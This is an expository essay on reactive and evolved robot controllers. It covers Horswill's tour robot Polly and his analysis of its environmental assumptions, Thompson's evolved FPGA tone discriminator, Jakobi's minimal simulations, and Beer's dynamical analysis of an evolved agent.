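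Maes concluded that the robots and programs in this field looked more like "a bag of hacks and tricks" than the product of general principles, and she left open whether the field would become a science or a branch of engineering.

Michael Wooldridge is harsher in *Intelligent Agents*. Supporters of reactive systems say that the overall behaviour emerges from simpler behaviours in an environment, but Wooldridge thinks the word "emerges" suggests that nobody can understand how it does. He concludes that there is no principled method for making such a system do a particular task, only laborious trial and error. Designers could manage a few layers, typically fewer than ten, but with many more the interactions became too complex to understand. Brooks himself had listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

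However, one of Wooldridge's own examples is easy to understand. Luc Steels designed a controller for vehicles that collect rock samples on a distant planet. Its rules are in order of priority, with avoiding obstacles first. Next come dropping samples at the base, carrying them back to the base and picking up new ones. If none of these applies, the vehicle moves at random. (In Wooldridge's simplified version of subsumption the lowest layer always wins, whereas on Allen the higher layers took over from the lower ones.)

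The samples lie in clusters and the vehicles cannot send each other messages, so Steels had them leave trails of radioactive crumbs. A vehicle bringing back samples drops two crumbs at a time, and a vehicle following the trail outwards picks up one. The trail to a good site therefore gets stronger with each successful trip. When the samples run out, vehicles following the trail keep picking up crumbs but no longer drop any, so the trail disappears.

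It is easy to see why this works, and why a vehicle has to drop more crumbs than it picks up. The same reasoning could help someone design a different team of collecting robots. Some reactive systems can therefore be understood, and Wooldridge's argument from the word "emerges" is weak. His argument about size is stronger. XCON's programmers could not reliably predict how thousands of readable rules would interact, and designers of layered robots had the same trouble with far fewer behaviours, partly because the robots' surroundings affected every interaction.

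### A can and a coffee cup

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, asks how much intelligent activity is possible without concepts. In his account, an agent has a concept only if it can find what stays the same across contexts and combine it with other things it has found in this way. Someone with the concept of red can think about red apples or red paint, and can consider whether another object is red.

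Kirsh agrees with Brooks that an agent can do without concepts when its immediate surroundings contain enough information to choose the next action. In a jigsaw, for example, a player can tell from a piece and the gap whether the piece fits, and placing it correctly never spoils a later move. Making tea for guests is different, because the number of cups depends on people who may be in another room.

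His main example of transfer is a robot that can pick up a Coke can and, he thinks, should also be able to pick up a coffee cup. If its controller relies on a red streak and a shiny round surface, it may not respond to the cup. Engineers can add layers for cups and other objects until the controller is so complicated that they have to redesign it. A more abstract description, such as an upright object that fits between the fingers, would cover the can and many cups.

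Herbert only partly matches this example. It detected cans by their shape, but its hand closed on anything that broke the beam, so it could presumably have gripped a narrow cup without any change to that reflex. Kirsh accepts that some modules may work on both objects, and says the problem is with modules that depend on specific features of cans. On Herbert, that module would be the can finder.

A robot that followed moving objects is a more difficult case for Kirsh. It used two unreliable visual routines, one that tracked a blob in the image and one that detected motion, and switched to the other when one failed. Brooks and his colleagues saw it chase a black trash can, a pink plastic flamingo and even a grey notebook on a grey carpet. Nothing in the program represented an object. The robot could follow all these things because its designers had recognised that they all moved and had built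 it to respond to movement.

This meets half of Kirsh's definition. The robot responded to something constant across contexts, but could not combine it with anything else. Nobody could tell it to follow the flamingo and ignore the trash can, because the program did not distinguish them. Toto, which Mataric built after Kirsh wrote his paper, came closer to meeting the other half. It could combine links between landmarks into routes that nobody had programmed, but it could do this only with places.

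Kirsh also separates what a robot needs to represent from what its designer needs to understand. He imagines a robot that recognises a door by its top-right and bottom-left corners. This works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a new kind of door. The robot can get through doors without representing those conditions, but an engineer who wants to use the same method in another building has to know them. So even if Brooks was right that robots can do without concepts, designers may still need concepts to apply what they learned from one robot to another.

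### Principles and idioms

Pfeifer tried to set down what researchers had learned from building such robots. He chose design principles rather than a formal theory because the field was still changing quickly.

One principle, ecological balance, is that a robot's sensors, motors and processing should match in complexity. Pfeifer imagines researchers who add a camera to a small robot with two motors and a few infrared sensors because they want to do more interesting experiments. The camera supplies much more data, but the robot can still only drive around, so the categories it learns will not be much more interesting than before. Adding a gripper as well would give the robot more to learn about.

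Another principle, sensory-motor coordination, is that perceiving and classifying things involves acting on them. A robot that tries to pick up pegs can learn to tell small ones from large ones because the large ones are too heavy to lift. The value principle is that the robot also needs some way to judge what is good for it. Its designer can provide reflexes that make it approach and grasp pegs, and a signal that strengthens learning whenever it picks one up.

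These principles can apply to robots with very different bodies and programs, so they are more widely reusable than a wall-following module. They are also vague, since Pfeifer uses "complexity" in its everyday sense and two designers could easily disagree about whether a robot is balanced. He says that the principles are for people who want to understand intelligence, and that engineering requires different ones. They therefore don't answer Wooldridge's objection, since he was asking how to build a system for a particular task.

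In *Architectures and Idioms*, Joanna Bryson and Lynn Andrea Stein propose a more practical way to share design knowledge. People who work with one architecture may find it hard to adopt a useful feature of another. Bryson and Stein suggest restating the feature as an idiom, a pattern that programmers can express in the architecture they already use.

Their main example is the Basic Reactive Plan. This is a short list of steps in order of priority, each with a condition and an action. The program repeatedly checks the list and carries out the highest step whose condition holds. A plan for collecting cans could be:

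1. If holding a can at the bin, drop it.
2. If holding a can, go to the bin.
3. If a can is within reach, grasp it.
4. Otherwise, wander.

If someone takes the can away before the robot reaches the bin, the second condition no longer holds and the robot goes back to searching. If someone hands it a can, it goes straight to the bin. The programmer needs no special rule for either event and can see from the list why the robot responds as it does. Steels's rules for collecting rocks have almost the same form.

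Bryson and Stein describe implementing the plan in three architectures, Ymir, PRS-CL and JAM, and discuss how to do it in a fourth, Soar. This is good evidence that a method can transfer, although PRS-CL and JAM are closely related. The idiom provides the structure of the plan, but a programmer working with a different arm still has to work out what "within reach" means for that arm.

Bryson's *The Behavior-Oriented Design of Modular Agent Intelligence* offers a method for building a whole agent. It includes rules for dividing the agent into modules, reactive plans for deciding which module acts, and guidelines for revising the design during development. This answers Wooldridge's claim that no principled method exists, at least for organising the work. Developers still have to run the agent to see whether it does what they wanted, but when it doesn't, they can inspect and change an explicit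 order of priorities.

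## Polly: making a reactive robot's hidden assumptions explicit

Polly was a small wheeled robot that gave tours of the seventh floor of MIT's AI Laboratory in the early 1990s. Ian Horswill built it as a doctoral student under Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein, and described it in *Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (1994). Like Brooks's layered robots, it ran many simple processes at once. Horswill also developed a method for identifying which features of a building the robot depended on, and which parts of its design would still work in a different building.

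Polly patrolled the corridors with its camera pointing at the floor, so it could detect people only by their legs. When someone stood in front of it, it offered a tour and asked them to wave a foot to accept. It then led the visitor around and played a prepared speech at each landmark it recognised. One of its lines was "By the way, I don't understand anything I'm saying." On one filmed tour, the visitor misunderstood the offer and stepped aside, and the program registered the movement as a wave.

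### Counting carpet pixels

The camera supplied an image 64 pixels wide and 48 pixels high, 15 times a second. To find free space, the program did the following with each image:

1. It compared the brightness of every pixel with the pixels to its left and above it. If the two differences added up to 15 or more, on a scale that ran to 510, it marked the pixel as textured. It also marked very dark pixels, because edges are hard to detect in the dark.
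2. It started at the bottom of each column of pixels and moved up until it reached a marked one. The number of pixels it had passed was the height of the column.
3. It steered towards the side with the taller columns.

Suppose there is a chair ahead on the right. The program might count 14 pixels of bare carpet in the columns on the left and only 4 on the right, so the robot turns left.

The full controller steered to make the shortest column on the left equal to the shortest on the right, and it also used the point where the lines of the corridor converge. The shortest column in the middle third of the image set the speed, so Polly slowed down as it approached an obstacle and backed away if someone walked up to it quickly.

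All this works only if the floor is flat and looks plain. On a floor with large black and white squares, the scan would stop at the edge of the nearest square, and Polly would behave as if obstacles surrounded it. But as Horswill points out in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, the source code contains no reference to a flat floor, except perhaps in a comment. The code only compares brightness values and counts pixels.

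A more conventional robot might use stereo vision, which sounds more general. It would take pictures with two cameras, match features such as edges, and calculate each feature's distance from how far it shifts between the pictures. But a plain carpet has no features to match, so the program has to assume that the floor continues as a flat surface, and it could miss a sudden drop between two plain floors. Horswill warns that designers often overlook such assumptions because they choose test images that happen to satisfy them.

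### Conditional equivalence and habitats

Horswill's method compares a specialised system with a more general one that does the same job. The comparison depends on what counts as the same behaviour, which the designer has to decide, often by asking only whether the robot works.

Let C be a constraint on the environment, such as "the floor is plain". Two agents are conditionally equivalent given C if they behave equivalently in every environment that satisfies C. (The formula in the paper literally allows the two agents to be in different environments, which would be far too strict. The accompanying text makes clear that both should be in the same one.)

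Horswill gives the example of two animals that need to detect other animals. One uses shape, colour and smell, while the other treats anything that moves as an animal. They behave identically where only animals move. If the wind starts blowing the bushes, that constraint no longer holds and their behaviour may differ.

An agent's habitat is the set of environments in which it works. Call the general system g, the specialised system s, and their habitats H(g) and H(s). A derivation changes g into s through a series of intermediate systems s₁, s₂ and so on. Each step makes the system cheaper or simpler, and each has its own constraint:

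- g is equivalent to s₁ given C₁,
- s₁ is equivalent to s₂ given C₂,
- and so on, until the last step reaches s, given Cₙ.

If each C also stands for the set of environments that satisfy it, the result is:

H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets, and ⊇ means that the set on the left contains the one on the right. To see why the containment is true, take any building where g works and all the constraints hold. Since g works there and C₁ holds, s₁ works too. Since s₁ works and C₂ holds, s₂ works, and repeating this step for the remaining constraints shows that s works.

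The formula identifies environments where s will work, but s won't necessarily fail in others. The specialised system may work in places where the general one does not, or a constraint may be stricter than necessary. Horswill writes that when an environment breaks a constraint, the designer knows which simplification will fail. This is slightly stronger than his formula supports, because the designer only knows which simplification is no longer guaranteed to work.

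### From two cameras to one

For Polly, g is a stereo system that measures the distance to every visible feature and works out which parts of the floor are free. Horswill turns this system into the pixel-counting program with three substitutions.

He begins by replacing the calibrated distance with any measure that increases with distance, a step he calls decalibration. If there are 3 metres of free floor on the left and 1.5 on the right, the robot will find more room on the left whether it measures in metres, feet or some uneven scale. Decalibration requires only that the robot use the measurements for comparisons, and it places no condition on the building.

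Next, he uses height in the image in place of distance. For a level camera, the distance to a point on a flat floor is

d = f h / y

where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels, h is the height of the camera above the floor, and y is how many pixels the point appears below the horizon. Suppose f is 50 pixels and h is 0.6 metres, so that d = 30 / y. An obstacle that meets the floor 20 pixels below the horizon is 1.5 metres away, and one that meets it 10 pixels below is 3 metres away. If the image has 24 rows below the horizon, the columns of bare carpet in front of these obstacles are 4 and 14 pixels tall. These are the column heights in the chair example, and the robot can turn left without calculating either distance.

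It also doesn't need to know f or h. If someone knocks the camera down to 0.5 metres, the columns become about 7 and 16 pixels tall, and the robot still turns left. (Polly's camera tilted downwards, which makes the formula more complicated, but Horswill proves that height in the image still increases with distance.)

This substitution assumes that obstacles rest on a flat floor and don't stick out beyond their base, which he calls the ground-plane constraint. A pyramid balanced on its point would violate it. So would a shelf 1 metre away whose lower edge is 0.3 metres above the floor. With the same level camera at its original height of 0.6 metres, that edge appears 50 × (0.6 − 0.3) / 1 = 15 pixels below the horizon, exactly where an obstacle on the floor 2 metres away would appear. The robot would treat the shelf as twice as far away as it is.

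The remaining problem is to tell obstacles from floor, which in general could be harder than stereo vision. Horswill replaces an obstacle detector with a texture detector, which is valid under the background-texture constraint. This constraint requires any markings on the floor to be finer than a certain size and every obstacle to have some coarser markings. Nothing in view can be too close to the camera, and the lighting must be even. A filter that responds only to the coarser patterns will then pick out the obstacles but not the floor. A floor's pattern looks finer from farther away, so a carpet that looks plain at the minimum distance also looks plain beyond it.

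The proof shows that many edge detectors would work, and Polly used one that ran quickly on its processor. "No one cares what edge detector Polly uses", Horswill writes, because the part another designer can reuse is the condition the floor must meet.

He also gives a shorter argument for unmarked obstacles, such as a plain box. The texture detector still finds the box's outline, as long as the box differs in brightness from the carpet and is completely in view. If the box is so close that its lower edge is below the image, the scan starts on the box and counts its plain side as carpet.

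### A patterned carpet

Suppose the laboratory replaces the plain carpet with one that has large squares in two shades of blue. The edges of the squares trigger the texture detector, so texture no longer separates the floor from the obstacles, and that substitution fails. The other two substitutions remain valid because the robot still only needs to compare left with right, and obstacles still stand on a flat floor, so height in the image still increases with distance.

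The designer therefore needs a new way to pick out carpet pixels, but can keep the column counting and the steering. A colour detector would work if nothing else in the corridor is blue. Horswill suggests colour as a replacement and points to other researchers' road-following systems, but he could not try it on Polly because its hardware did not support colour. The original method would still work on a carpet with a very fine weave, because the constraint only rules out coarse markings.

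The analysis of Polly connects each property of the building to one part of the program, so a designer knows what to replace and what to keep. This addresses Maes's complaint about wall-following modules more precisely than a general warning that a module depends on its surroundings.

### Choosing a route without a plan

Horswill applied the same method to Polly's navigation around the laboratory. Here the general system is a planner that searches all the robot's possible positions and headings, stores the resulting path and then follows it.

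In a building made of corridors, the robot has to choose a direction only at intersections. If its start and goal are both intersections, the planner can search a small network of intersections and leave the rest to a program that follows corridors. The laboratory's corridors also formed a grid, which removed the need to search. If the goal was to the north and there was a turn to the north, the robot took it.

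The controller still seems to need a memory of which direction it has chosen while it travels between intersections. Horswill writes that "Polly stores its state in its motor." A robot that has chosen to go north is already facing north, so Polly didn't need to store the direction separately.

A designer can undo one simplification and keep the others. In a building with a more complicated layout, a planner could choose the turns while the simple program still followed the corridors. If the corridors formed a grid but were full of furniture, the robot might need a planner to get along each corridor but not to choose which corridor to take.

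### Where Polly failed

Horswill tested the prediction that Polly's steering would work in other buildings with plain carpets and obstacles that stood on the floor. He took the robot to the other floors of the building and to the computer science department at Brown University, and changed none of the program's settings. It followed corridors and avoided obstacles on every floor except the ninth and the basement, and it worked at Brown where there was enough light. The main problems with obstacle detection were:

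| Situation | What happened | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny tiles on the ninth floor and in the basement | Polly braked for reflections of the ceiling lights | The floor looks plain |
| A boundary between two plain carpets | The program treated the line as an obstacle | The floor looks plain |
| Sunlight from an open office door | Polly stopped and tried to go around the bright patch | The lighting is even |
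| An object as bright as the carpet | The black-and-white camera did not distinguish it from the floor | Obstacles look different from the floor |
| Dim corridors at Brown | Polly sometimes drove into walls | None in the analysis |

The analysis accounts for sunlight, carpet boundaries and objects as bright as the carpet. The shiny floor is less clear, because the proof considers floor markings and the evenness of the light but not floors that reflect like mirrors. A designer could check that the tiles had no pattern and the lights were even, conclude that the ninth floor was safe, and still find that the robot braked for a reflection.

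At Brown, the walls did differ from the carpet, but in dim light the camera often failed to detect the boundary between them. The constraints describe the building but don't state that the camera must also be adequate. Both cases show that an analysis of a robot's hidden assumptions can itself rely on unstated ones.

Brown also had a staircase going down, which breaks the ground-plane constraint. The robot might have seen the edge of the top step as an obstacle and stopped in time, but Horswill writes that he "was not brave enough to test it". The formula can't predict whether the robot would have stopped, because it only guarantees success where the constraints hold.

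He dealt with carpet boundaries by adding a routine that detected a boundary straight ahead and made the program ignore horizontal edges until the robot had crossed it. The routine did not help when a boundary ran alongside a wall, so Polly stayed in the strip between them.

Other failures involved more than one part of the robot. After workers fitted dimmer lights in Polly's own corridor, the robot swerved to avoid a dark patch and lost sight of the wall on its right. The missing wall triggered a rule that identified the elevator lobby by its open space, so Polly turned as if it had arrived there. This sequence is easy to trace afterwards, but a separate list of constraints for each part would not have made it obvious in advance.

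Place recognition was the weakest part of the system. *Polly* (Horswill, 1993) reports that the robot recognised the kitchen in eight of ten trials driving west and in all ten driving east. After someone moved the water bottles in the doorway, it never recognised the kitchen when driving west, because the program compared the scene with a stored image.

### Starting from a specification

Horswill started with a working robot and looked for the assumptions behind it. Rosenschein and Kaelbling worked in the opposite direction. In their approach, called situated automata, they produced a controller from written assumptions, using a compiler that turned formal descriptions into circuits.

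Suppose the designer states that a signal from the left sensor means an object is close on the left, that turning right moves the robot away from it, and that the robot must never touch anything. From these statements, the compiler can derive that the left sensor should trigger the motor command for a right turn. The robot then needs only this connection and does no reasoning about objects while it is moving.

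The result is a reactive system with a symbolic description. If the robot turns at the wrong moment, an engineer can check whether one of the statements was false. According to the lecture slides *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, the circuit can also have a provable limit on its response time, which is valuable for a robot that has to stop before it hits something.

The hard computation happens earlier, when the compiler does the reasoning. Even if every statement in the description is simply true or false, *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* classes the compilation as equivalent to an NP-complete problem. In the worst cases, the time that every known method needs for such problems grows enormously as they get larger. Thirty true-or-false statements already have about a billion combinations. A compiler may be able to rule most of them out quickly, but no known method guarantees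 this for every description. Compilation is harder still with a richer language that can describe objects and the relations between them.

The designer also has to know what to write down. Horswill observes that designers rarely have a complete formal description of an environment unless it is a simple virtual world. Someone writing a specification for Polly before building it would have had to think of reflections in floor tiles and morning sunlight. If they left these out, the compiler could produce a circuit that was provably correct for the building they described but failed in the real one.

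Rosenschein and Kaelbling's approach is therefore most useful when people can describe the environment fully and need a guarantee. Horswill's approach suits a robot that already works for reasons its builder only partly understands.

### What the method requires

Horswill's method must start from a general system, so what it can show about Polly depends on what people know about that system. If nobody knows exactly where the stereo system works, nobody knows H(g), and the formula's guarantee is relative to something uncertain. This difficulty arises here because, on a plain carpet, the stereo system also depends on an unstated assumption about the floor.

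The method also needs someone who can name the constraints. Horswill had written Polly's program and watched it run for hundreds of hours. He presents the analysis as something to do after a robot works, not as a way to design the first version. He rarely understood his sensors and the environment well enough for his first algorithm to be reliable, and he thought deriving a program from constraints that later proved false was a waste of effort. He regarded the constraints as partial theories of the environment, which people have to test like any other theory.

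There is good evidence that Polly's program transferred. Horswill reports that people moved the pixel-counting algorithm to half a dozen other robots and ran it in classrooms, auditoriums and conferences. He also reports that a commercial version of the collision avoidance system was available by 1994. The documentation for OpenMV's *Polly* still describes the algorithm for users of a small programmable camera. It also states the assumption that the pixels at the bottom of the image show clear floor, which would warn a user about the plain box too close to the camera.

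This mostly shows that a part and a method transferred. There is less evidence that the reasons transferred, but Polly itself provides some, because it applies the idea behind decalibration to a different problem, steering along a corridor. To steer, the program estimated the point where the corridor's lines converge. It extended a line from each edge pixel to the top of the image and averaged the positions where the lines reached it. The estimate was generally too close to the middle of the image, but on the correct side. Horswill proved that such an estimate is good enough for steering, provided that the correction increases with the error and is zero only when the error is zero. The proof also assumes that the robot can change its rate of turn almost instantly.

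He hoped designers would eventually collect enough of these results to build robots from something like an engineering cookbook, with each entry stating a simplification and the conditions under which it was safe. Polly is an encouraging example, but it had only a handful of constraints, and its designer knew what every part of the program was for. The method is much harder to apply to evolved controllers, which may rely on features of their surroundings that nobody has noticed.

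## Evolved circuits and evolved neural controllers

Horswill could list what Polly depended on because he had written its program, but nobody writes the systems that artificial evolution produces. A computer generates a population of random designs, scores each one on a test that a person has chosen, and makes the next population from altered copies of the best. After thousands of rounds, one of the designs may do the job well, though nobody chose its parts or had a reason for them. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, recommend treating an evolving circuit as a black box and scoring only what it does.

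### Two tones and a hundred cells

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes evolving a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a 100-cell corner of the chip. The circuit had to distinguish between square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

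With a clock, the circuit could do this easily by counting ticks during each cycle of the tone. But Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The procedure was as follows:

1. A desktop computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string specified the functions and connections of all 100 cells.
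2. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage.
3. The score was the difference between the average output for one tone and the average output for the other.
4. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer bred the other 49 from parents that tended to have high scores, often by joining the start of one string to the end of another. It also flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each.

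Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took more than two weeks. Thompson was busy with another project and did not have to attend to the experiment.

He did have to find a suitable score. Evolution failed in earlier attempts, when he checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a 0. A score based on average voltage rewarded very small improvements. That lesson is useful in other evolutionary experiments, but it does not explain the final circuit.

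The best random circuit put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, he could see no errors on the oscilloscope.

### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then had a program pick cells at random and fix their outputs at 0 or 1. If the circuit still worked, the program left the cell fixed and tried another. In the end only 32 of the 100 cells mattered.

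Some cells had no path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held their outputs constant. Doing this to one of them made the circuit much worse, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A wiring diagram of the circuit therefore leaves out part of how it works.

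He also moved the final population to another region of the same chip. The circuit that had scored best lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the population again had a circuit with a perfect score. The original circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

During evolution the chip's temperature had stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit could measure time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

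### A circuit that is still while it measures time

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to find out how the circuit worked. They drew it as a diagram of ordinary logic gates, which showed three linked parts containing loops. While the input is high, two of the parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. The third part, which produces the output, does not change either.

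The circuit appears to do nothing while the input is high, and its output changes only after the input falls. Within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output takes the right value, which depends on how long the input was high.

The two researchers checked this in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside of the chip and saw no activity, and a detector they built for very short signals also found none. A computer simulation of the circuit never distinguished the tones, and neither did a copy made from separate chips.

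They did learn a lot from an early ancestor of the circuit, the first in the run to respond to frequency. After each pulse it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. In the final circuit, one part starts to oscillate in a similar way when the input falls, and the other two turn the difference into a steady output. The timing of the signals between the parts is critical. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside the path of these signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells.

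They could not find the physical property that changes during the pulse. They guessed that a small, unintended store of charge on the chip slowly fills or drains, but could not confirm it.

This partial explanation was still useful for prediction. An evolved circuit might pass its short tests and then fail after hours of use, because an irregularity in its own activity builds up. In this circuit, every high half of the input wave returns the logic to the same fixed state, so Thompson and Layzell could conclude that such a failure was very unlikely without knowing how the circuit measures time. They could not predict which other chips it would work on, because that depends on the timing mechanism.

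### Selection keeps whatever scores well

The circuit came to depend on one piece of silicon because every test took place on that piece. Selection keeps any design that scores well, even one that relies on a regularity the experimenter may not know about.

A simpler example is a circuit that Layzell evolved to produce a signal at a set frequency. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the circuit had no internal loop to generate the signal. It acted as a radio, picking up the electrical hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the oscilloscope. The computer was unintentionally part of the test conditions.

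Evolved robots take similar shortcuts. In *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, Urzelai and Floreano describe one that told shapes apart by comparing the activity of just two light receptors, with no further image processing. They regard this simplicity as an advantage for a robot that has to react quickly, but point out that an observer often can't predict which features of the surroundings an evolved controller uses, or which changes it will tolerate. Networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors, can also pick up unintended regularities.

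Engineers normally avoid the problem by giving up some of what the hardware can do. Thompson describes the usual approach as dividing a system into parts, limiting how the parts can affect each other, and repeating this at higher levels. In digital design, for example, Gordon and Bentley note that designers treat a component as a perfect logic gate although it is really an analogue amplifier. They cannot use its other behaviour, but the abstraction holds on every working chip of the same type, so the design transfers.

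Evolution can work within such limits. Gordon and Bentley describe a system that compresses black-and-white images for high-precision printers by predicting each pixel from some of its neighbours. Evolution chose only which neighbours to use, and a fixed function made the prediction. The system compressed images about 50% better on average than JBIG, the international standard. Evolution produced a list of pixel positions that a person can read and another machine can use to decode the image. This suggests that the trouble with Thompson's circuit came less from evolution than from the freedom he gave it, which was the purpose of his experiment.

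### More chips, or less simulation

One remedy is to vary the test conditions so that a design can't score well by relying on any one of them. Thompson planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. Each circuit would have to work on every chip. He expected this to take no longer, because the chips could run in parallel. He later evolved a frequency discriminator that worked over a wide range of temperatures.

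Testing on real robots is slower. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment that took 65 hours to run 100 generations and evolve a small robot that could move around without collisions. Harder tasks might need thousands of generations. A simulation can run much faster, but a controller that works in simulation may fail on the robot, a problem researchers call the reality gap.

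The usual response was to make the simulation as accurate as possible. Jakobi argued that this could never be enough, because every simulation leaves some things out and gets the rest slightly wrong. He proposed modelling only a few interactions between the robot and its surroundings, such as how its infrared sensors respond to a nearby object and how its wheels respond to motor commands. He called these interactions the base set, and used the term implementation aspects for everything else, which is in the simulation only because the program needs some value to run.

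Suppose a simulated sensor returns exactly zero when no wall is in range, because nobody measured what the real one does. A controller could evolve to treat an exact zero as a sign of open space. The real sensor's reading fluctuates, so the controller fails on the real robot.

Jakobi solved this by randomising the implementation aspects from one trial to the next. If the reading in open space is 0 in one trial and 12 in another, a controller that relies on zero will fail too often to be selected. The designer also varies the base set a little, so that controllers have to tolerate small errors in it. Jakobi observes that controllers which keep correcting themselves tend to tolerate such errors well. The wall-following robot with two opposing rules is an example.

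Jakobi tested these minimal simulations on two robots. A small wheeled robot called Khepera had to do a simple memory task, and a robot suspended from an overhead frame had to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle under very noisy conditions. He reports that controllers that were reliable in simulation were also extremely robust on the real robots. He counted a transfer as successful if the robot reliably did its task, even if it moved differently from the simulated one.

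He hypothesized that it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete a simulation is, provided the designer follows this method. Success on two tasks is good evidence that the method can work, but not enough to support such a broad claim. The designer still has to choose a base set sufficient for the task and guess how much to vary it.

The method also provides some explanation without anyone inspecting the network. If a controller succeeds no matter how the other features vary, it is probably relying only on the base set. Before the controller enters a real building, the designer therefore has a list of the features it may depend on, somewhat like the one Horswill had for Polly's habitat. The list doesn't show how the controller uses those features.

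### Evolving rules for changing the weights

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, object that adding noise or varying the tests requires the experimenter to know in advance what might make a controller fail. This objection is stronger against testing on several chips than against minimal simulations, because Thompson had to think of temperature before he could vary it, whereas a simulation's programmer can find every feature in its code. But it applies to both when the surroundings change in a way nobody anticipated.

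Their alternative was to evolve rules for changing the weights instead of the weights themselves. Each robot begins its life with small random weights and moves at random. Every 100 milliseconds, each connection changes according to one of four rules:

w(new) = w(old) + η Δw

Here w is the strength of the connection, between 0 and 1, and η is a learning rate. The change Δw depends on x, the activity of the neuron sending the signal, and y, the activity of the neuron receiving it. The simplest rule is

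Δw = (1 − w) x y

Under this rule, a connection gets stronger when both neurons are active. If the connection strength w is 0.5, the learning rate η is 0.3 and both neurons are fully active, w rises to 0.65. Two other rules also weaken the connection when one particular neuron of the pair is active and the other is not. The fourth rule strengthens the connection when the two neurons have similar activity and weakens it when their activities differ by more than half of the maximum.

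A Khepera robot had 50 seconds in a rectangular arena to switch on a light and then stay under it. Driving over a black area at one end turned on the light at the other end, and the score was the share of the time that the robot spent on a grey area beneath the light while it was on. The robot could not detect the colour of the floor, but a black stripe on the wall marked the switch. Reaching the switch earned no points in itself, though a robot that never reached it scored zero.

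The network had 12 neurons, each connected to every neuron including itself, for 144 connections. Evolving a separate 5-bit description for each connection would take 720 bits. Floreano and Urzelai gave all the connections into a neuron the same rule and learning rate, which took only 60 bits.

Urzelai and Floreano report that these robots solved the task much faster and better than robots with fixed evolved weights. The robots also coped with changes in sensory conditions and arena layout, and their controllers transferred from simulation to real robots and from one kind of robot to another. In another experiment, Floreano and Urzelai let evolution choose between fixed weights and rules, and the best robots used rules.

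The method of finding suitable weights transferred to the second robot, so it did not need the weights that had worked on the first. Anyone can read the four rules, but they produce new weights in every lifetime. To find out why a robot turned left, a person still has to analyse the network that developed in that robot.

### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Randall Beer came much closer to explaining a whole evolved system in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). His simulated agent moves left and right along a line while an object falls towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven sensors measure distance along rays that fan out upwards. The network has 14 neurons: seven for the sensors, five in between and two that drive the agent sideways.

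Each neuron follows the equation

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(yⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

The state of neuron i is yᵢ, and τᵢ sets how slowly it changes. The sum adds the signals from the other neurons, each multiplied by the weight wⱼᵢ of its connection. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps each signal between 0 and 1. The bias θⱼ sets where the signal rises, and the gain gⱼ sets how sharply. Iᵢ is input from a sensor. If nothing else acts on the neuron, the term −yᵢ makes its state decay to zero.

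What such a network does depends on its earlier inputs as well as its current one, so predicting its output requires knowing its history. This is true even of a single neuron connected to itself. Suppose the connection's weight is 8, the neuron's bias is −4 and its gain is 1. With no input, the neuron's state can settle at about 0.17, where its output is 0.02, or at about 7.83, where its output is 0.98. If the input rises to 2, the state can settle only at a high value. An input of 2 that lasts long enough switches the neuron on, and it stays on after the input has gone.

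Dynamical systems analysis looks for the states in which a system can settle and for the starting points that lead to each one. Beer applied it to the agent and the falling object together. In simplified form, two more equations link them:

Iᵢ = Sᵢ(x, h)

dx/dt = −V(y)

Here x is the sideways distance from the agent to the object, and h is the object's height. The first equation gives the sensor input for an object in that position. In the second, the agent moves with velocity V, which depends on the network's state, and x changes at the same rate in the opposite direction. The movement changes the input, which changes the network's state, which in turn changes the movement. This is a mathematical version of the point about the ant on the beach, because the network's equations alone do not produce a path.

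The agent first moves under the object, whatever its shape. It then sweeps from side to side beneath it, and finally stays there or moves away. Beer studied this behavior at three levels: the agent and object as one system, the way each affects the other, and the properties of individual neurons that produce the agent's side of that interaction.

To isolate the agent's contribution, he held an object still in each position and worked out the sideways velocity at which the network would settle. This gives a map of where the agent would tend to move towards a circle or away from a diamond. A real trial doesn't follow the map exactly, because the object keeps falling while the network is still adjusting to its last position. The map and this delay help explain the sweeping and the final outcome.

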